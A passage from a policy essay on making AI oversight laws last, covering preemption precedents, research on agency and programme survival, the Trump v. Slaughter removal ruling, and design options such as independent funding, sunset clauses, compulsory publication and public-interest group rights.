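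Small differences in wording mattered for decades. In 1992 the Supreme Court held that the 1965 law, which mentioned only a "statement", did not stop smokers from suing tobacco companies under state law. It held that the later wording, "requirement or prohibition", blocked claims that advertisements after 1969 should have carried stronger warnings, but not claims of fraud.

States kept their power to tax cigarettes and restrict smoking indoors, and used both heavily, so the ceiling protected tobacco advertising far better than smoking itself. The FRONTIER Act also leaves states some powers, but it imposes much more demanding duties than a printed warning, so the tobacco comparison fits the 2025 moratorium better.

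### Mortgage lending

In the years before 2004, several states passed laws against predatory home loans, limiting high fees and penalties for early repayment. In January 2004 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, ruled that most such laws did not apply to those banks. It argued that national banks needed uniform rules, and it issued its own standard against lending without regard to a borrower's ability to repay. The OCC also had a financial interest in the ruling, because fees from the banks it supervises fund it. JPMorgan Chase and HSBC switched from state to national charters later that year.

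The ruling exempted only some lenders, so economists could compare them with the rest. *The Impact of Federal Preemption of State Antipredatory Lending Laws on the Foreclosure Crisis* (Lei Ding, Roberto Quercia, Carolina Reid and Alan White, 2012) found that default risk on some types of loan rose at the exempted banks relative to lenders still under state law. *Credit-Induced Boom and Bust* (Marco Di Maggio and Amir Kermani, 2017) found that preemption raised annual lending by 11% between 2004 and 2006, and that house prices grew faster as a result. Borrowers in the affected areas fell behind on their loans less often during the boom and more often in the bust that followed, so the policy would have looked successful in 2006.

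Di Maggio and Kermani, with Sanket Korgaonkar, also found that rival lenders offered riskier terms in places where the exempted banks were strong. The studies are fairly good evidence that preemption made lending riskier in states that had tried to prevent this. They do not show that it caused the financial crisis, since most subprime loans came from lenders the OCC did not supervise.

In 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act narrowed the OCC's power to preempt state law. It also created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which may decide whether a state law conflicts with the bureau's founding statute. A state law that gives consumers greater protection does not conflict. Trahan's revised bill needs a similar procedure, because a state law can be stricter in one respect and weaker in another. But the official who makes such decisions can change with an election. The bureau read the preemption clause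 in the federal credit-reporting law narrowly in 2022 and broadly in 2025, after a new president had taken office, although Congress had not changed the clause.

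## Designs meant to make oversight last, and the evidence on them

A new government can change how an agency interprets the law or close the agency altogether. In the United States, closures have been more common than agencies' reputation for permanence suggests.

### How long agencies, programmes and laws survive

Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, collected data on 426 federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997, excluding purely advisory bodies. By the end of 1997, 251 of them, or 59%, had ended. The article gives 62%, which does not match its own counts. Lewis estimated that an existing agency's chance of ending in a given year was about 67% higher under a president from a different party than the president in office when the agency began. The chance was about twice as high when one party held both Congress and the presidency, and more than three times as high when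 full control had passed from one party to the other.

Agencies created by statute were about half as likely to close as those created by executive action. The American AI testing body rests on an executive decision, so it belongs to the more fragile group. The divided government that begins in January 2027 should protect existing agencies somewhat, regardless of their merit.

Lewis does not count a name change alone as a termination. By that standard, the AI testing body has survived both renamings, even though its mission changed in 2025. Survival figures like these capture displacement but mostly miss conversion.

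*After Enactment* (2010), by Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell, applied a similar survival analysis to programmes rather than agencies, following every federal domestic programme established between 1971 and 2003. Programmes were more likely to end as the partisan make-up of Congress moved away from that of the Congress that had created them. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, the political scientist Eric Patashnik put the study's estimate of a programme's risk of ending or changing form at 4% to 5% a year during its first decade. At that rate, 60% to 66% of programmes would reach their tenth year intact.

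Older programmes are safer, partly because interest groups and officials have had time to build up around them, according to UChicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*. After Republicans won the House in 2010, Howell predicted that spending cuts would probably fall only on programmes from the previous two years. That prediction did badly, because a 2011 budget law led to across-the-board cuts in 2013 that hit old and new programmes alike. An established programme may therefore be hard to end but can still lose funding.

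Statutes also change. Maltzman and Shipan (2008) argue in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law* that the stability of a significant law passed by Congress depends partly on conditions at its passage, especially whether the parties shared control of government and how far the House and Senate disagreed. Those conditions don't fully determine whether a law lasts, since Democrats had full control of Colorado's government both when they passed the state's AI law and when they replaced it. Amendments may also strengthen a law, so its stability is a poor measure of how much protection it provides.

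Good performance does not reliably protect an agency from closure. Among British executive agencies between 1989 and 2012, those that missed their targets were no more likely to close than those that met them. Ministers tended to close agencies that earlier ministers had created.

### Reforms that create their own defenders

In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), Patashnik argued that reforms benefiting the general public last when they change who has money and plans at stake. Airline deregulation survived because established airlines rebuilt their networks around hub airports and new ones entered the market, so few companies would have gained from a return to regulation. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 removed many tax breaks in return for lower rates. But hardly anyone had made investments that depended on those breaks staying closed, and later Congresses opened new ones.

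An audit law could create defenders in the same way, whether or not they care about safety. Auditors would earn fees from it. Insurers that used audit findings to price AI developers' coverage would lose information if the audits stopped. Developers that had already paid to comply would want their rivals to pay too.

Whether these groups form depends on how the law is written. Illinois requires audits, which gives auditors customers they can count on. California's scheme is voluntary, so if developers ignore the IVOs, there will be no IVO industry to lobby for the law. Postponing a law also delays the investments that would help protect it.

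Companies with a stake in a rule can still fail to preserve it. American power companies held tradable permits to emit sulphur dioxide, and in the mid-2000s each permit sold for hundreds of dollars. By 2012 the permits were nearly worthless, because court rulings and new regulations had overtaken the old system.

The same groups may also defend a bad rule. Texas garages earned fees from mandatory annual car safety inspections, and their trade association fought to keep the inspections even though research on whether such inspections prevent accidents is mixed. The state dropped most of the inspections in 2025. AI auditors would have as much reason to defend a checklist that never reveals a problem, because their income depends on companies having to hire them. A demanding audit may also be less profitable than an easy one. Patashnik's mechanism therefore protects the requirement to have audits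 better than it protects the quality of those audits.

### Six designs and their side effects

Legislators can also try to design the law itself to last. Each of the usual designs makes one kind of change harder and another easier.

| Design | Change it makes harder | Change it makes easier |
|---|---|---|
| Protected leadership | Conversion by a new president | Bureaucratic drift |
| Independent funding | Policy drift as budgets shrink | Conversion to suit whoever pays |
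| Automatic updating | Policy drift as technology improves | Bureaucratic drift, if officials control the formula |
| Sunset clause | Policy drift through neglect | Displacement, if renewal fails |
| Compulsory publication | Conversion that outsiders cannot see | Policy drift, as required reports become routine |
| Formal role for public-interest groups | Bureaucratic drift towards industry | Conversion to the groups' own aims |

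### Protected leadership

Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, tested whether protection from presidents helps agencies survive. He estimated the chance that each of 423 agencies from the same period would last 50 years. Agencies whose leaders served fixed terms had about a 35% chance, compared with 25% for the rest, though the statistical evidence for the difference is weak. Agencies that had to include members of both parties were more than twice as likely to last.

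Lewis argues that protected agencies stay closer to what the typical member of Congress wants, so Congress has less reason to close them, but he assumes that link instead of testing it. Another possible explanation is that Congress protects the agencies it values most, although he controls for an agency's function and political conditions at its creation.

Even when the law protected commissioners from dismissal, presidents could change an agency by filling vacancies. Lewis cites research by Susan Snyder and Barry Weingast, who found that presidents took about two years on average to gain control of the National Labor Relations Board through appointments.

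On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court largely ended this form of protection for federal regulators in *Trump v. Slaughter*. President Trump had fired the two remaining Democrats on the five-seat Federal Trade Commission, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. A 1914 law allowed dismissal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Six justices held that this limit violates the separation of powers, and overruled a 1935 precedent that had upheld it. They reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who must be able to remove the people who exercise it for him. Two days later, the commission voted on preempting state AI laws.

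The ruling directly concerns one commission, but dozens of others have similar protections. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now probably remove their members at will if the commissions issue binding rules, decide cases or sue companies. A federal AI regulator would do at least one of these things. The court did not decide whether Congress can still protect lower-ranking officials appointed by an agency's head from removal.

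The Federal Reserve is an exception. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the court upheld its governors' protection from removal without cause, citing the country's history of independent monetary policy. Congress cannot protect AI oversight by assigning it to the Federal Reserve, because the court also said that the Federal Reserve may not receive regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy", as Jones Day's *SCOTUS Except for Federal Reserve Board For-Cause Removal Provisions Governing Independent Agencies* (2026) reports.

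Congress could put AI testers in the legislative branch. The head of the Government Accountability Office serves a 15-year term, and the president cannot fire him. Such an office could test models and publish the results but could not enforce the law against a developer. Congress could also close it, as it closed its own Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. States have more freedom because the ruling concerns the president's powers, while state constitutions set governors' powers.

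The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could instead require a minimum number of commissioners, or a supermajority of them, before an agency acts. On a commission with seats for both parties, a supermajority rule would give the minority a veto. But a president who can fire commissioners can also leave an agency with too few to function. The National Labor Relations Board could not decide cases for most of 2025 after Trump fired board member Gwynne Wilcox. These rules prevent hasty conversion but risk paralysis, and paralysis helps anyone who benefits from policy drift.

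### Independent funding

Lewis found that agencies with more budgetary freedom also lasted longer. Those exempt from ordinary White House budget review had close to a 60% chance of lasting 50 years, compared with 20% for the others. But only 39 agencies had this exemption, and they included offices that belong to Congress or the courts and government corporations with their own income, so the exemption may explain only part of the gap.

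The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau shows how much independent funding depends on an agency's leadership. The bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve, so Congress does not vote on its budget every year, and the Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in 2024. But the director has to request the money, and in February 2025 the acting director, Russell Vought, requested none for the next quarter. That July, Congress cut the maximum the bureau could request by almost half. It used a budget bill, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate, so the bureau's funding was easier to change than its legal powers.

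A statute could require automatic payments instead, perhaps from a levy on developers. The regulator would not have to request money, but if five large companies funded it, it might worry about losing one of them. The bank supervisor that overrode state lending laws in 2004 was funded by fees and had a similar incentive to keep the banks that paid them. A fixed levy that companies could not avoid by moving or changing their legal status would reduce this problem.

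### Automatic updating

The United States has used automatic updating for Social Security pensions since 1975, and the increases have protected retirees from the kind of drift that eroded the minimum wage. But with automatic updating, an error in the formula also recurs every year until someone changes it. The original formula, which Congress passed in 1972, overcompensated future retirees for inflation, and Congress had to correct it in 1977.

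A compute threshold would be more vulnerable to this problem because estimates of AI efficiency vary widely. Suppose the law cuts the threshold to a third of its previous level each year, while the computation needed for a given ability falls to a sixth. After three years, the threshold is eight times too high. If the rates are reversed, it is eight times too low and covers models legislators meant to exclude.

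Officials could correct the threshold if the law let them depart from the formula and made them publish their reasons. The default would still matter, because companies that want a higher threshold have to argue for it if it falls automatically, but only have to prevent a decision if it stays put. Automatic repair also removes some of the agenda-setter's leverage in Callander and Martin's model, which may be one reason legislators rarely adopt it.

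### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause forces legislators to look at a law again, but it also lets a law end without a majority voting against it. In 1994, Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years. President George W. Bush had said he would sign a renewal, and in March 2004 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to attach one to another bill. But the Senate then rejected the whole bill, House leaders never held a vote on renewal, and the ban expired that September.

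A law can even lapse by accident. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from some lawsuits when they share information about cyberattacks, had support from both parties but expired on 30 September 2025 as the government shut down. Congress revived it about six weeks later.

A hypothetical audit duty, with invented numbers, illustrates when a sunset clause is worth the risk. In this example, a bill needs 60 of 100 Senate votes, and at year three either the duty's supporters or its opponents hold 55 seats and the presidency. The duty provided 10 units of public benefit a year when it passed, but its testing standard has since become outdated.

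| Majority at year three | Three-year sunset | Permanent law |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly | Supporters renew and update the duty after giving concessions to five opponents: 8 | The duty continues with its old standard: 6 |
| Hostile | Opponents let the duty lapse: 0 | Opponents lack the votes for repeal, but officials enforce the duty weakly: 3 |

The friendly majority does better under the sunset because the five swing senators want mild audits and would dislike having none. Under permanent law, they can refuse an update and keep the outdated standard. If p is the chance of a friendly majority, the sunset is worth 8p on average. Permanent law is worth:

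6p + 3(1 - p) = 3 + 3p

The sunset is therefore better only if supporters have more than a 60% chance of holding power when it expires. That calculation changes if the audits turn out to cost more than they are worth, because the sunset makes it easy for a hostile majority to end a bad rule that a permanent law would keep in place.

Legislators can improve the odds that an expiring oversight law is renewed by making something opponents value expire on the same day, as the June 2026 federal draft did with preemption. A review clause is safer still because the law continues unless legislators change it. The clause requires a public report at year three, but legislators can ignore the report, and they face much less pressure to act than under a sunset.

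### Compulsory publication

Making violations public can change behaviour even without new penalties. Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead (2008) studied 517 water suppliers in Massachusetts after a federal law required them to report violations of drinking water standards to their customers. The larger suppliers had to mail the reports directly, which reduced their violations by 30% to 44%.

The evidence on restaurant hygiene grades is less encouraging. Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie (2003) credited the grades posted in Los Angeles restaurant windows with a 20% fall in hospital admissions for food-related illness. Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader (2019) re-examined the data and found no such effect once they accounted for a salmonella outbreak that had raised admissions before the grades began.

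Under most AI laws, developers publish a safety framework that they write themselves, which gives them a reason to promise only what they already do. Water suppliers, by contrast, report results against a legal limit. Publication would probably achieve more if the law specified some of the contents, such as how many days outsiders tested a model and which serious weaknesses remained at release. If government testers had been under a similar duty, the White House's reported limits on publication could have been challenged in court. Some test details would have to stay secret, and officials could use that exception to withhold more than necessary.

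### Public-interest groups

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992) proposes a way to watch both the regulator and the company. They start from the observation that regulators get more information and quicker repairs when they cooperate with companies, but that the same closeness makes capture easier. Their solution, which they call tripartism, is to give a public-interest group three rights:

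- to see all the information the regulator has
- to take part in its negotiations with the company
- to bring the same legal actions as the regulator

An official who wanted to favour a company would then have to hide it from the group. The company might try to capture the group too, so Ayres and Braithwaite want different groups to compete for the role. They accept that a zealous group could also wreck useful cooperation.

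Workplace safety provides some indirect evidence. David Weil (1991) found that unionized American workplaces were more likely to receive safety inspections, and that their inspections were longer and resulted in higher fines. But unions have members on site who know what is wrong, while a campaign group without access and technical staff would know little about a developer's unreleased model. Wei and colleagues recommend more technical expertise in civil society, and funding that does not come from industry.

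Legal rights can also attract people with other aims. California's Proposition 65, passed in 1986, lets private citizens sue businesses that fail to warn about certain chemicals. A few law firms bring many of the cases, and businesses warn about trivial risks to avoid being sued. For AI, a right to see findings and demand a written explanation from the regulator would carry less of this risk than a right to collect penalties.

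### The claims of later voters

Thomas Jefferson made the democratic case against lasting laws in a letter to James Madison in 1789. He proposed that every law expire after 19 years, arguing that one generation has no right to bind the next. He added that the power to repeal was not enough, since factions and corruption can stop a majority from using it. Madison replied that laws with an expiry date would unsettle everyone who had relied on them.

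Technology makes Jefferson's worry more pressing because early legislators know so little. Dickinson argues that they have to guess how a technology will develop and legislate before the questions are settled. Premature rules may lock in early designs. He thinks delegating to an agency does not necessarily help, because rulemaking has become so slow and legally risky that agencies avoid updating their rules.

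Insulation also has a political drawback. In the late 1930s, Senator Harry Truman wanted an independent commission to regulate the nation's waterways so that transport would not become a "political football". According to Lewis, Truman complained as president that transport policy was fragmented and unresponsive, and he came to support a single department under presidential control. The majority in *Trump v. Slaughter* makes a related argument that voters can hold a president responsible only for officials he can remove.

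The best reply is that short-lived rules can also thwart later voters. The weapons ban expired even though most senators had voted to renew it. The effects of having no rule can be just as hard to reverse, since a later majority can't recall a dangerous model once people have copied it. Dickinson would rely on general law developed by judges, but that law is also durable, and voters have little direct control over federal judges.

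This reply is a better argument for protecting some parts of an AI law than others. A compute threshold or a list of required tests is a guess about technology and should be easy to revise. A duty to let outsiders check a company's claims depends much less on how models work, and it helps future voters find out whether the rest of the law was a mistake. Protecting that duty more strongly than the technical details would leave future majorities free to change policy with better information.
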